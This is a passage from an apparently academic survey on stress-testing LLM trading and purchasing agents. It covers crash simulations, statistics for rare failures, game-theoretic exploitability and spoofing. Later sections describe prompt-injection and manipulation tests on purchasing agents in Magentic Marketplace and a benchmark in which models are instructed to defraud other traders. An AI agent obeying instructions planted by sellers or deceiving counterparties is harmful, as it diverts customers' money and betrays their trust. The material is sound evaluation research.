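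A tester can save still more by scripting the stand-in's behaviour instead of measuring it. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and Joshi, 2026) tested a currency's reserves in 1,200 crisis scenarios with simulated traders, liquidity providers, arbitrageurs and attackers. It used mock agents programmed to behave as in a crisis, and ran LLM agents only to show that doing so was feasible. Tests of this kind can reveal weaknesses in the reserves, but they are poor evidence about how LLM agents behave.

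### The scenario

The scenario is the event imposed on the market. Wang and Saxena used a fake headline that by itself lowered the price by 0.1%, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes that lowered it by 2.6%, and a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes that lowered it by 9.2%. The first two are smaller than the 5% fall that they count as a flash crash, so a crash can only come from the agents' reactions. The third exceeds 5% before any agent trades, which makes the frequency of crashes uninformative, so they measured how much deeper the fall became.

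A test should also include quiet periods. An automatic halt that freezes trading after any small fall would pass every crash scenario but would be unbearable in daily use. In an hour without a shock, Wang and Saxena's halt stopped trading an average of 0.6 times among 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times among 400 Gemini agents. They also simulated true bad news, because a safeguard that protects investors from a false report could trap them when the report is true, though this did not happen in their market.

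### Experimental controls

The most basic control is a run without the agents. It shows that 9.2 points of the 17.3% crash would have happened anyway and that the 400 agents added the other 8.1. Ross and colleagues used a similar baseline, a market of only noise traders, which buy and sell at random. They then replaced these traders with LLM agents step by step, whereas Wang and Saxena added agents to the existing market. Replacing traders shows the effect of who is trading, but adding agents combines this with the effect of the same traders holding more shares. Adding agents may be closer to what happens when a new product attracts new customers.

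The runs with and without agents should also use paired random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Wang and Saxena ran each setting with the same 50 seeds, so that each pair of runs had the same random price movements and the same shock. If σ is the standard deviation of the result across runs and ρ the correlation between paired runs, the standard error of the difference between two settings with n runs each is

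√(2σ²(1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose that σ is 3 percentage points and n is 50. Without pairing, ρ is 0 and the standard error is 0.6 points. If pairing raises ρ to 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.19 points. Achieving the same precision without pairing would take ten times as many runs.

Pairing is easy to break by accident. If all agents share one random number generator and the changed agent draws one extra number, every agent that draws after it gets different numbers, and the two runs are no longer comparable. Byrd and colleagues solved this in ABIDES by giving each agent its own generator. Other agents then behave differently only if the market has changed.

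A stress test also needs to vary the number of agents, because failures can appear suddenly as more are added. In the earlier worked example, 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents crashed after the fake headline, compared with 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300.

Changing one factor at a time then shows what a result depends on. Wang and Saxena varied market depth, random noise, the size of the agents' holdings and several other settings this way. Giving each agent its own decision cycle, between 60 and 600 seconds, so that their orders spread out helped most. With 400 agents, this cut the share of headline runs that crashed from 100% to 13%. But changing one factor at a time can miss the effects of combinations. When they also raised the number of agents to 600, 97% of runs crashed, so the varied cycles had only raised the number of agents at which crashes became common.

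The last control is to mix models. When the agents were split equally among the three models, 400 agents deepened the 9.2% crash to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% when all followed DeepSeek's model. Ross and colleagues put only one model at a time into their markets, which probably exaggerates how alike agents would be on a large exchange. That setup is plausible for a single platform, though. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a service on which 3,505 customer-funded agents, all running on the same model, traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days.

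### What to measure

For purchasing agents, a natural measure is welfare as a share of the best possible, where welfare is the value of the goods to the buyers who get them, minus the sellers' costs. Suppose two hotel rooms cost £50 each to provide. Anna values the first at £120 and the second at £100, while Ben values them at £110 and £60. The best allocation gives Ben the first room and Anna the second, for a welfare of £210 − £100 = £110. If Anna's agent is quicker and takes the first room, leaving Ben the second, welfare is £180 − £100 = £80, or 73% of the best possible, even though both agents did what their customers wanted.

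Prices don't appear in this calculation, because whatever the buyer pays, the seller receives. If a seller's agent talks Anna's agent into paying £95 instead of £70, welfare is the same but Anna is £25 poorer. A tester therefore also needs to measure the principal's loss against a stated alternative, such as the cheapest suitable offer for a shopper. Wang and Saxena compared each investor with one who had kept the 300 shares, and found that the investors behind 400 agents lost 5.2% of their holdings because of the fake headline. The price recovered within minutes, but the agents had sold near the bottom.

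The usual measure of a fall in financial markets is drawdown, the largest drop from an earlier peak as a percentage of that peak. Wang and Saxena measured it from the true value of $100 instead. An average drawdown can hide the worst runs. With loss limits as the only safeguard, the average drawdown after the fake headline was 3.6%, much smaller than a flash crash, but 6% of the runs crashed.

Crash frequency is the share of runs with a crash, so it depends on how a crash is defined. Wang and Saxena counted a crash when the price fell 5% below true value within the hour, while Pham and colleagues counted one when it fell 1.93% within one second. A 2% drop in a second is a crash only by the second definition, and a 6% slide over 20 minutes may be one only by the first. The two studies' crash rates therefore can't be compared with each other, though each study's rates can be compared across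 settings of the same simulation.

Orders may become concentrated before anything goes wrong, so concentration can give an early warning. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If ten sellers get equal shares of the orders, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If purchasing agents send 70% of orders to one seller and divide the rest equally among the other nine, it is about 0.5. For trading agents, concentration in time also matters, and a tester can record the share of orders that arrive in the busiest minute.

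### The pass rule and rare failures

A tester should fix the pass rule before seeing any results, or it will be tempting to pick a definition of a crash that the agent happens to avoid. Wang and Saxena marked a setting as a failure if at least 5% of runs crashed or, in the scenario with a 9.2% crash, if the agents deepened it by at least one percentage point. This rule usefully compares the agents with a market that lacks them, but it relies on too few runs.

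Suppose that the true chance of a crash in any run is p. The chance of seeing no crash in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, a tester can rule out every value of p for which this chance is below 5%, so the highest rate still allowed after n clean runs is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

If a population of agents never crashes the simulated market in 50 runs, its true crash rate could still be as high as 5.8%, or about one run in 17, at 95% confidence. To rule out a crash rate of 1% at the same confidence level, the tester needs 299 runs without a crash, because that is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

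| Runs without a crash | Highest crash rate still allowed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one run crashes, showing that the crash rate is below 1% takes 473 runs instead of 299. The tester must have planned for 473 from the start, because adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the calculation. With live calls, 299 runs of 400 agents would take about 1.8 million model decisions, which is another reason to use stand-ins. The same arithmetic applies to the stand-in. If a model never sells in nine answers to one situation, its true rate of selling there could still be as high as 28%.

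Under Wang and Saxena's 5% rule, a population fails if it crashes in at least three of 50 runs. A population with a true crash rate of exactly 5% would still pass 54% of the time. This hardly affects their main findings, which rest on crash rates near 100%, but it matters for the settings that look safe. Ross and colleagues used five runs per condition in their main experiment, which was enough to show large differences in average pricing errors but would be far too few to estimate the rate of rare crashes.

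Runs that share seeds also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Wang and Saxena found that the exchange's trading pause never started in 300 headline runs, which covered three models and two population sizes, with the same 50 seeds used for each combination. Reusing the seeds was right for comparing the settings, but it also means the runs are not independent trials, so the 1% bound doesn't strictly apply.

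The acceptable crash rate depends on how often the scenario occurs. If a market goes through ten such hours a year, a crash rate of 1% an hour means an almost 10% chance of at least one crash that year. Some testers will prefer to search for the worst scenario instead of drawing scenarios at random. They may find more failures that way, but the share of runs that fail then no longer estimates how often failures would occur.

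## Measuring how an agent fares when others adapt

The crash rate from a stress test describes a market in which every participant keeps the same strategy. In a real market, customers drop agents that earn less than the alternatives, and competitors study the agents that do well. Three measures from game theory, regret, NashConv and exploitability, account for such changes by comparing what a player earns now with what somebody could earn by changing strategy.

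### Regret, NashConv and exploitability

Let uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) be player i's average earnings from strategy s when the other players use the strategies σ₋ᵢ. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, define the player's regret as

regretᵢ(σ) = maxₛ uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ),

the earnings from the best alternative minus the earnings from the current strategy. In the earlier pricing game, when both sellers charge £10, each earns £200 but could earn £300 by undercutting, so each has a regret of £100. When both charge £9, their regret is zero.

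For a deployer, regret is the money a customer misses out on by using this agent instead of the best available one, given how everyone else behaves, and so it is also the customer's incentive to switch. Low regret does not mean the outcome is good, since the sellers with zero regret earn £50 a day less than the sellers with a regret of £100.

NashConv adds up the regrets of all the players:

NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ regretᵢ(σ).

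Total regret is £200 when both sellers charge £10 and zero when both charge £9. It is zero only in an equilibrium, so a marketplace operator can use it to judge how far a population is from one. But a hundred players with a regret of £1 each give the same total as one player with a regret of £100, so the operator also needs to know the largest regret.

Exploitability measures how much an opponent who has worked out a strategy can gain from it. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, the exploitability of player 1's strategy is

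maxₛ u₂(σ₁, s) − v₂,

where v₂ is what player 2 earns in equilibrium. Suppose an agent must buy shares either in the morning or in the afternoon, and a hostile trader takes £10 from it by correctly guessing which. In equilibrium the agent chooses at random and loses £5 on average. An agent that always buys in the morning loses £10 to a trader who has noticed, so its exploitability is £5. If it buys in the morning 70% of the time, its exploitability is £2. Yet against a trader who guesses at random, all three agents lose £5, and a test with that trader would rate them equal.

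Some researchers define exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. In most markets both sides can gain from a trade, so an opponent's gain is not necessarily the agent's loss. A deployer should ask for both the opponent's gain and the agent's loss.

### A good strategy that spreads

Suppose many purchasing agents meet in random pairs, and each uses either strategy A or strategy B. The table shows what an agent earns from one meeting.

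| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| **A earns** | 2 | 6 |
| **B earns** | 3 | 5 |

Today every agent uses strategy B and earns 5. A developer who tests strategy A in this market finds that it earns 6 and recommends it. The first customer to switch earns more, but if every agent switches to A, each earns 2.

If a share p of the agents use A, then A earns 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p on average, and B earns 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p. The two are equal when p is one half, and every agent then earns 4. This is the equilibrium. Customers who switch towards the better-paid strategy will also tend to reach it. In the replicator dynamics, a standard model of such switching, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its lead over the average:

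dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

This is positive when fewer than half use A and negative when more than half do, so the market moves towards an even split from any mixed starting point. Each switch makes sense for the customer who makes it, but all customers end up with 4 instead of 5. The developer's test overstated A's eventual earnings by 50%.

Regret doesn't measure this loss either. An agent's regret is 1 whether everyone uses A or everyone uses B, although agents earn 5 in one market and 2 in the other.

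### Building the payoff table by simulation

In a realistic market nobody knows the payoffs in advance. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates them by simulation and then treats the results as a game. It works as follows:

1. Choose a small set of strategies, such as several trading rules, or several language models with different instructions.
2. Simulate every combination of these strategies many times.
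3. Enter each strategy's average earnings in a payoff table.
4. Solve the table for an equilibrium.
5. Search for a strategy outside the set that earns more against this equilibrium.
6. If there is one, add it, simulate the missing combinations and solve again.

Suppose that in the example above the search finds a strategy C, which earns 5 against A and 4 against B. Against the evenly split population C earns 4.5, more than the 4 the others earn, so the old equilibrium no longer holds. The tester then simulates meetings with C and finds that A and B each earn 2 against it, while C earns 3 against itself. Now the only population in which no agent gains by switching is one where everybody uses C, so predicted earnings fall from 4 to 3.

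Adaptation can also leave the agents better off. Wellman and his co-authors simulated three bidders in a series of three auctions, each bidding 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item was worth to them. If two bidders bid 70%, the third does best by bidding 50%, which earns it 29.9, compared with 22.0 if it also bids 70%. But in the only equilibrium, all three bid 30% and earn 51.5 each. Their gain presumably comes at the seller's expense.

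That table needed only ten combinations, at 10,000 simulations each. If n interchangeable agents choose among k strategies, the number of combinations is

(n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!),

which for 28 agents and 11 strategies comes to about 473 million. Researchers therefore often solve a smaller game in which each player stands for a group. In the version called deviation-preserving reduction, 28 agents become four players. To find what one player earns from a strategy, the tester simulates one agent using it while the other 27 split into three groups of nine, each with its own strategy. This preserves the effect of a single agent changing its mind, and it cuts the table to 1,001 combinations. The approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, but Wellman and colleagues report that it has been reasonably accurate for a range of natural games.

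### Training new strategies

The fifth step, the search for a better strategy, originally relied on analysts to think of candidates. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) automated this search in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* with a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO starts with one random policy for each player. A policy is a strategy in the form of a program that picks an action in each situation. PSRO fills in the payoff table and calculates how often each player should use each policy. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents that use the existing policies at those frequencies, adds the new policy to the table and repeats.

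The opponents' policies don't change while the new one trains, so each round of training is an ordinary single-agent problem. The method becomes multi-agent because it solves the table again after every round.

An agent that learns alongside the same partners can fit them too closely and do badly with anyone else. If it trains only against equilibrium opponents, it never learns to handle strategies the equilibrium leaves out. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every earlier policy a minimum chance of appearing as an opponent. A purchasing agent needs similar variety because it will meet clumsy and outdated sellers as well as the best ones.

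In a two-player game with finitely many strategies, the method eventually reaches an equilibrium if it finds exact best responses, though it may have to try every strategy first. In practice, reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, and the payoff table grows quickly, reaching 160,000 entries with 20 policies for each of four players. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes game simulation from the procedure to reduce the computation required. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write the new policies as code, which is much easier for a reviewer to read than neural network weights.

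### Spoofing in a market that adapts

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), Wang and Wellman simulated a market to study how spoofers' false orders mislead traders who read the order book. Wang, Hoang and colleagues extended the work in a longer 2021 paper with the same main title. Their market had 28 or 65 ordinary traders, who could choose among eleven strategies: seven "zero intelligence" rules, which ignore other traders' orders beyond the best current prices, and four belief learners. The spoofer kept a large false buy order just below the best genuine one to make demand look stronger than it was.

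Before the spoofer was introduced, belief learners appeared in most equilibria and usually made the market work better. In a calm market, 28 traders together achieved about 99% of the greatest possible gains from trade, compared with 92% when none of them could learn from the order book.

They then added the spoofer while everyone else kept the same strategies. Prices rose in all the markets with learners. On average, the learners in the 65-trader markets lost 238 units of surplus (their gains from trade) and the other traders gained 40, for a net loss of about 200 out of roughly 43,000.

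Finally, they solved the game again with the spoofer present. The table shows results for three of the nine market environments, which differed in how much the share's true value moved and how accurately traders could observe it. The table gives a range where the researchers found several equilibria.

| Environment (65 traders) | Learners, no spoofing | Learners, spoofing | Surplus, no spoofing | Surplus, spoofing |
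|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes in value, accurate observation | 71–95% | 70% | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
| Medium changes, medium accuracy | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| Large changes, medium accuracy | 32–37% | 0% | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |

In the third market the loss was more than 2,000, about ten times the average loss with fixed strategies. Spoofing had made learning unprofitable, so traders stopped learning, and the market lost the benefit of their learning as well. A test with fixed traders would have missed most of this damage. But the third market is not typical. In most environments some traders kept learning, so spoofers still had traders to deceive. In two markets with very inaccurate observation, surplus was slightly higher with spoofing.

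The same method can test remedies for spoofing. Wang and colleagues hid the best prices on both sides of the order book from traders and let the manipulator decide whether spoofing was still worthwhile. With nothing hidden, it always spoofed. In the market with medium changes and medium accuracy, hiding one price level led to four equilibria, three without spoofing and one in which the manipulator spoofed 71% of the time. With two levels hidden, it spoofed 90% of the time in the only equilibrium they found, so an exchange can't assume that hiding more of the book gives more protection. Where the share's value changed a lot, hiding prices did more harm than good because the learners needed the information.

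Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two new spoofing strategies in simulated markets and found that spoofing was much less profitable, and less harmful to others, when liquidity was high. Testing an agent in a highly liquid market may therefore understate the danger of spoofing if the agent will trade illiquid shares.

### Opponents trained to win

A tester evaluating one agent can hold that agent fixed and train an opponent to beat it, without computing an equilibrium. The trained opponent is an adversarial policy, and its winnings estimate the agent's exploitability.

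The best-known example is from the board game Go. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, when it ran at superhuman settings. The policies won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, though they did not play Go well by ordinary standards. Human experts could learn the method, and the weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained to resist it.

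KataGo was exploitable despite its excellent record against people and other programs, so a good average result against strong opponents is weak evidence of low exploitability. A trading agent is probably at greater risk than a Go program, because a counterparty that finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly for profit. But the Go attackers could play the program as often as they liked. A trading agent's operator can make it harder for attackers to practice by limiting how often strangers may query or trade with the agent.

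Training against an adversary can also strengthen an agent. In 2020 Thomas Spooner and Rahul Savani trained market makers in a simulation where an adversary set market conditions, such as the drift of the price, to hurt the market maker. The resulting strategies were more cautious and performed better when conditions changed. The tester has to decide how much power to give the adversary, because one that can move prices at will may teach the agent to avoid losses by not trading at all.

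### Scoring language-model sellers by regret

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured regret directly. In its benchmark, Bazaar, one LLM seller competes with three rule-based programs for 24 customers. In each round, the LLM chooses one of 125 product versions and a price for every customer, without knowing what the customers want. The rival programs raise their margins after a sale and lower them after a loss. Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers change their preferences without notice.

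The researchers know the hidden preferences, so they can calculate the best offer in hindsight. If V(x) is the customer's value for version x, c(x) the seller's cost and q the net benefit from the best rival offer, the highest possible profit is

max(0, maxₓ [V(x) − q − c(x)]).

Suppose a customer values the best version at $100, it costs $80 to supply, and the best rival offers a net benefit of $8. The seller could earn $12 by charging $92. If it charges $85, it wins the sale but has an underpricing regret of $7. If it charges $95, it loses the customer and has a loss regret of $12.

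| Model and reasoning effort | Share of hindsight profit | Missed by underpricing | Missed through lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extra high | 32.1% | $3,628 | $2,678 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 31.0% | $4,264 | $1,565 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 22.5% | $5,058 | $1,570 |
| GPT-5.4, none | 2.5% | $3,054 | $7,703 |

More reasoning made GPT-5.4 far better at winning customers, but it also missed out on more money by charging them too little. A single profit figure would not show this change, even though losing customers and underpricing need different remedies.

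Ahmed and her co-authors also ran two bandit algorithms, simple learning programs that repeatedly choose among options and see only the chosen option's result. One of them, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible payoff for each option based on what it has learned so far and picks the option with the highest. It earned $1,426 on average, more than six of the eleven language models earned in their basic configurations. The other, EXP4, earned $1,023. A deployer whose expensive agent can't beat Thompson sampling has good reason to ask what the agent adds. The best language models did recover much faster after customers' preferences changed, within five to ten rounds compared with about 30 for Thompson sampling. But some other models never recovered, including two that had learned fastest before the change.

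The low percentages in the table need careful reading because no real seller could earn the full hindsight profit, which is calculated using hidden preferences and rivals' actual bids. The calculation also holds those bids fixed in each round, although a seller that had charged different prices earlier would have faced different bids. A strong seller pushes its rivals to cut their margins, which lowers the profit it could still earn. Ahmed and colleagues checked for this by recalculating the scores with the same rival offers for every model. The top seven models stayed the same, and only two of them switched places.

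The benchmark is good evidence about pricing against simple adaptive competitors. It does not estimate exploitability, since none of the rivals tried to find the seller's weaknesses, and none of its markets included two language models. A deployer also cannot assume that a newer model will do better, since Claude Opus 4.7 captured 10.0% of the hindsight profit without extended thinking, compared with 29.5% for its predecessor.

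### Tournaments and unfamiliar partners

In a tournament, different teams enter their own agents, so testers don't have to invent all the opponents themselves. The Trading Agent Competition was a series of such tournaments for researchers, based on market games. In one game, agents representing computer manufacturers bought parts and competed to sell finished computers over a simulated year. In the 2003 tournament, agents repeatedly cut prices to ruinous levels, and researchers needed an empirical game analysis afterwards to understand why.

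A tournament ranking depends on who enters. Suppose one A agent and nine B agents from the earlier example all play one another. A wins, with an average of 6 against about 4.8 for each B. If there are nine A agents and one B agent instead, B wins, with an average of 3 against about 2.4 for each A. To reduce this dependence, analysts can rank each entry by its regret when all the others play an equilibrium strategy. In the example, A and B would then tie at zero.

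Melting Pot, which DeepMind researchers released in 2021, scores agents on how well they cope with unfamiliar behaviour. Its developers trained groups of background agents and kept them out of the tested agents' training. They then placed the tested agents among the background agents in more than 80 scenarios, some of which reward cooperation and some competition. A purchasing agent would need a similar test with sellers that its developer did not write, since it will meet such sellers as soon as it is deployed.

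However, the strangers are not trying to find the tested agent's weaknesses, so an agent could score well in both a tournament and Melting Pot and still lose badly to a trained adversary. An agent with low exploitability could also perform poorly, because a very defensive strategy may pass up profitable deals with cooperative partners.

### When the search finds nothing

If a trained opponent gains £3 per trade in the simulation, the agent's exploitability there is at least £3 per trade. If the opponent gains nothing, the exploitability may be zero, or the training may have failed. The search gives only a lower bound unless the tester can calculate the exact best response. Adding strategies to the set can raise but never lower the measured regret of a given population. A tester can check the search by planting a known weakness in a copy of the agent and seeing whether the training finds it.

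Noise can cause the opposite error. Suppose 20 alternatives are no better than the current strategy, and the simulation estimates the advantage of each with an independent standard error of £1. On average, the best of them will appear about £1.87 better by luck. The tester should therefore rerun the apparent winner with new random seeds before calling it a profitable deviation.

The choice of strategies can also determine the conclusion. When Wang and her co-authors let belief learners ignore the price level where spoofers tend to place their orders, spoofing no longer significantly reduced the traders' surplus. Their original set of eleven strategies had made the market look more vulnerable than it would be if traders could defend themselves this way. Likewise, a set of pricing strategies that never respond to past prices cannot reveal collusion that depends on punishing price cuts.

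Guaranteed accuracy is expensive. If payoffs range over an interval of width c, and the table has M payoffs, then

m ≥ c² ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

simulations of each combination are enough to estimate every payoff to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 payoffs that range from 0 to 100, an accuracy of 1 at 95% confidence takes about 53,000 simulations per combination. This bound is often far too cautious. In one example with 20 simulations per combination, Wellman and colleagues could guarantee payoffs only to within about 5.6, but the equilibrium they calculated had a true regret of just 0.01. Resampling the simulated data gave a more useful estimate, with regret below 0.72 at the 95% level.

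With language models, even modest accuracy can require too many model calls. If each simulated hour with 400 agents takes 6,000 calls, a full table for 11 strategies would need about 300 million, even with the reduction to four players and 50 runs per combination. A developer who only wants to know whether customers would abandon a population of 400 identical agents can simulate just that population and the ten variants in which one agent switches to an alternative, which takes about 3.3 million calls.

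## Hostile and manipulative counterparties in purchasing

A seller can send a purchasing agent messages that the agent must read to do its job, whereas an opponent in a payoff table can only pick a strategy from a list. An adversarial counterparty is one that gains when the agent decides badly. It may be a hard but honest bargainer, a deceiver who misstates facts, or an attacker who plants instructions in messages, and a fair test differs for each.

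### Bargainers, deceivers and attackers

A hard bargainer opens with a high price, concedes slowly, and keeps its lowest acceptable price secret. It does not lie, but it profits when the buyer's agent concedes more than necessary. To test an agent against one, the tester should fix the seller's cost and the item's value to the customer in advance. If a camera costs the seller $450 and is worth $600 to the customer, the two have $150 to divide, and the tester can record how much of it the agent wins. In some trials the cost should exceed the value, so that the right result is no purchase.

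Opening offers seem to influence the deals language models make. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models generally agreed on higher prices when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and that the average price was lower still when the buyer opened. However, a raw correlation can overstate this effect. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, the correlation between a buyer's opening quantity and the final quantity was 0.911 overall but only 0.349 or 0.310 among buyers of the same type. Much of the overall correlation arose because buyers with different needs opened and finished at different quantities. A tester therefore has to vary the opening offer while holding everything else fixed.

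To test an agent against a deceptive seller, the tester needs a record of the truth, and the agent needs a way to discover it, such as an inspection or the seller's trading history. If nothing distinguishes a false listing from a true one, buying from the false one doesn't show poor judgment. Honest sellers should make the same claims in other trials, because an agent that avoids being cheated by distrusting everyone is useless. It also helps to know how much more the agent will pay because of a claim. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) points out that an earlier study tested sales cues and prices in separate experiments and had to estimate the price equivalent by interpolation. A tester can measure it more directly by offering a listing with the claim next to a cheaper one without it.

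In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the hope that the agent will obey it as if it came from the customer. A seller's instruction contains no information about the goods, so it should not affect the agent's choices, and the tester can check this by comparing those choices with and without the planted text. The result means little unless the tester also states what the attacker knew and how many attempts it had.

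### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulation in which one LLM agent represents each customer and another represents each business. A central server carries all the messages. Customers' agents can search for businesses and pay, businesses' agents can propose orders with items and prices, and both can send text messages and fetch new ones. A customer's agent doesn't initially know which businesses can meet the request or at what price, and a business's agent doesn't know the customer's budget.

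The larger experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, in a market for Mexican restaurants or one for contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. The customer's utility from a purchase was

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price paid, F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, in a restaurant with live music. If her agent pays $10 at such a restaurant, her utility is $12. If it pays $9 at a restaurant without music, her utility is −$9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these figures over all customers. Unlike the welfare measure in the earlier hotel example, it leaves out the sellers, so higher prices reduce it.

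When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 came close to the highest possible welfare. With a keyword search, the commercial models did worse but still beat a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the extras.

Welfare fell when the agents received more search results. Microsoft's summary of the study, *Magentic Marketplace*, reports that raising the limit from 3 results to 100 lowered welfare from about 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 1,850 to 1,700 with GPT-4.1. For GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, the summary reports a 30% fall, while Bansal and colleagues report 44%. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred, and its welfare still fell from 1,700 to 1,350. Bansal and colleagues suspect that extra conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter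 the agent's context and make a poor offer more likely to arrive early.

### Which models resisted manipulation

In the manipulation tests, businesses put one of five kinds of text in their public descriptions: invented credentials, invented popularity, frightening claims about competitors, a planted instruction, or a stronger planted instruction presented as an emergency. An honest description served as the control.

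| Model | False or frightening claims | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version had some effect |
| GPT-4o | Some payments diverted | Often all payments diverted |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Payments diverted, especially by credentials and popularity | Often all payments diverted |
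| Qwen3-14B | Too few purchases to judge | Too few purchases to judge |

Testers should report purchases alongside losses, because an agent that rarely pays, such as Qwen3-14B, is hard to defraud. Some of the other rankings are uncertain. Microsoft names Sonnet 4, not 4.5, as the model that resisted all manipulation, and says in a caption in its summary that GPT-4.1 was significantly more vulnerable than Gemini. In both accounts, GPT-4o and the small open models were easy to redirect.

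The tests also mix two of the three cases. The stronger planted instruction contained false accusations against competitors, so an agent that gave in may have either followed the instruction or believed the accusations. The invented credentials tested distraction more than the ability to spot a fake, because the utility formula doesn't include prestige and an ideal agent would have ignored a genuine award too.

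These failures are good evidence that purchasing agents can be this easy to redirect. They are weak evidence of how common the problem is among current agents, because all these models date from 2024 and 2025.

### The advantage of answering first

The largest distortion in the study was a first-proposal bias, which did not require a hostile seller. When three proposals reached a customer's agent one after another, GPT-4o accepted the first every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87%. Bansal and colleagues describe this bias as giving response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

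That range is imprecise. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, an advantage of only 4.5 to 1, and the ratio has no upper limit when an agent never chose the third. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 choices per model in each market. If an agent picks the third proposal once in 15 choices, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 32%. The evidence that agents favor the first proposal is much stronger, because the bias appeared in every model that could reliably complete a purchase.

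Real sellers would learn, unlike the ones in these experiments. Suppose three sellers compete for 300 orders worth £1 of profit each, and buyers' agents accept the first offer 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. If all three sellers are equally fast, each earns £100. If one spends £50 on a faster system and is always first, it wins 240 orders and keeps £190, while its rivals earn £30 each. Paying for speed is each seller's best choice whatever the others do, so all three pay, split the orders equally again and keep £50 each. Buyers gain only quicker answers. Spending the same £50 on better food would have won hardly any orders, because the agents rarely compare the food.

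Speed can also directly reduce quality. A seller that checks its stock and works out a suitable price for the customer responds later than one that sends everyone the same offer. A seller that knows its offer will be accepted without being compared with others also has little reason to keep the price low.

A marketplace could remove much of this reward by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order. Bansal and his co-authors did not test such a rule, and it would help only if the agents then compared the offers. In their search tests, the leading models chose three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of their position in the list. But *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites the ACES benchmark, in which Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time.

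First-proposal bias is also a problem for testers, because the choices of an agent that takes whatever arrives first don't show how it weighs price against quality. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, therefore draws conclusions about a model's preferences only after confirming that order does not decide its choices.

### BazaarBench

The manipulators in Magentic Marketplace used text that the researchers had written. In *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the models do the selling themselves. *BazaarBench*, released in October 2026, simulates a second-hand marketplace where 100 agents list goods, haggle, arrange deliveries and rate one another. Unlike in Vending-Bench, which follows a single agent running a vending business, a promise made in one deal between agents can spoil another deal.

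The researchers first ran three base markets for 30 simulated days, stocked with goods from a public sample of eBay listings. GPT-5.5 controlled all 100 agents in one market, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in another and GPT-5.4-mini in the third. The researchers then copied each market as it stood on day 30, gave the same 20 agents to one of five models, and ran the copy for another seven days while the other 80 agents kept the original model.

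Each model traded under three sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions required agents to list only what they owned, describe it truthfully and protect personal information. The deadline instructions added targets of three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. The adversarial instructions directed agents to get money out of other traders, for example by listing goods they did not own. With five models and three markets, this made 45 runs.

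| Failure | Example | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated condition | A phone in "good" condition listed as "like new" | Records |
| Item not owned | A phone that the seller does not have | Records |
| Double promise | One phone promised to two buyers | Records |
| Early confirmation | A buyer confirms receipt before the delivery date | AI judge |
| Privacy breach or off-platform payment | A request for a phone number | AI judge for messages, records for photos |
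| Unsupported reputation claim | A boast of reviews that the profile doesn't show | AI judge |

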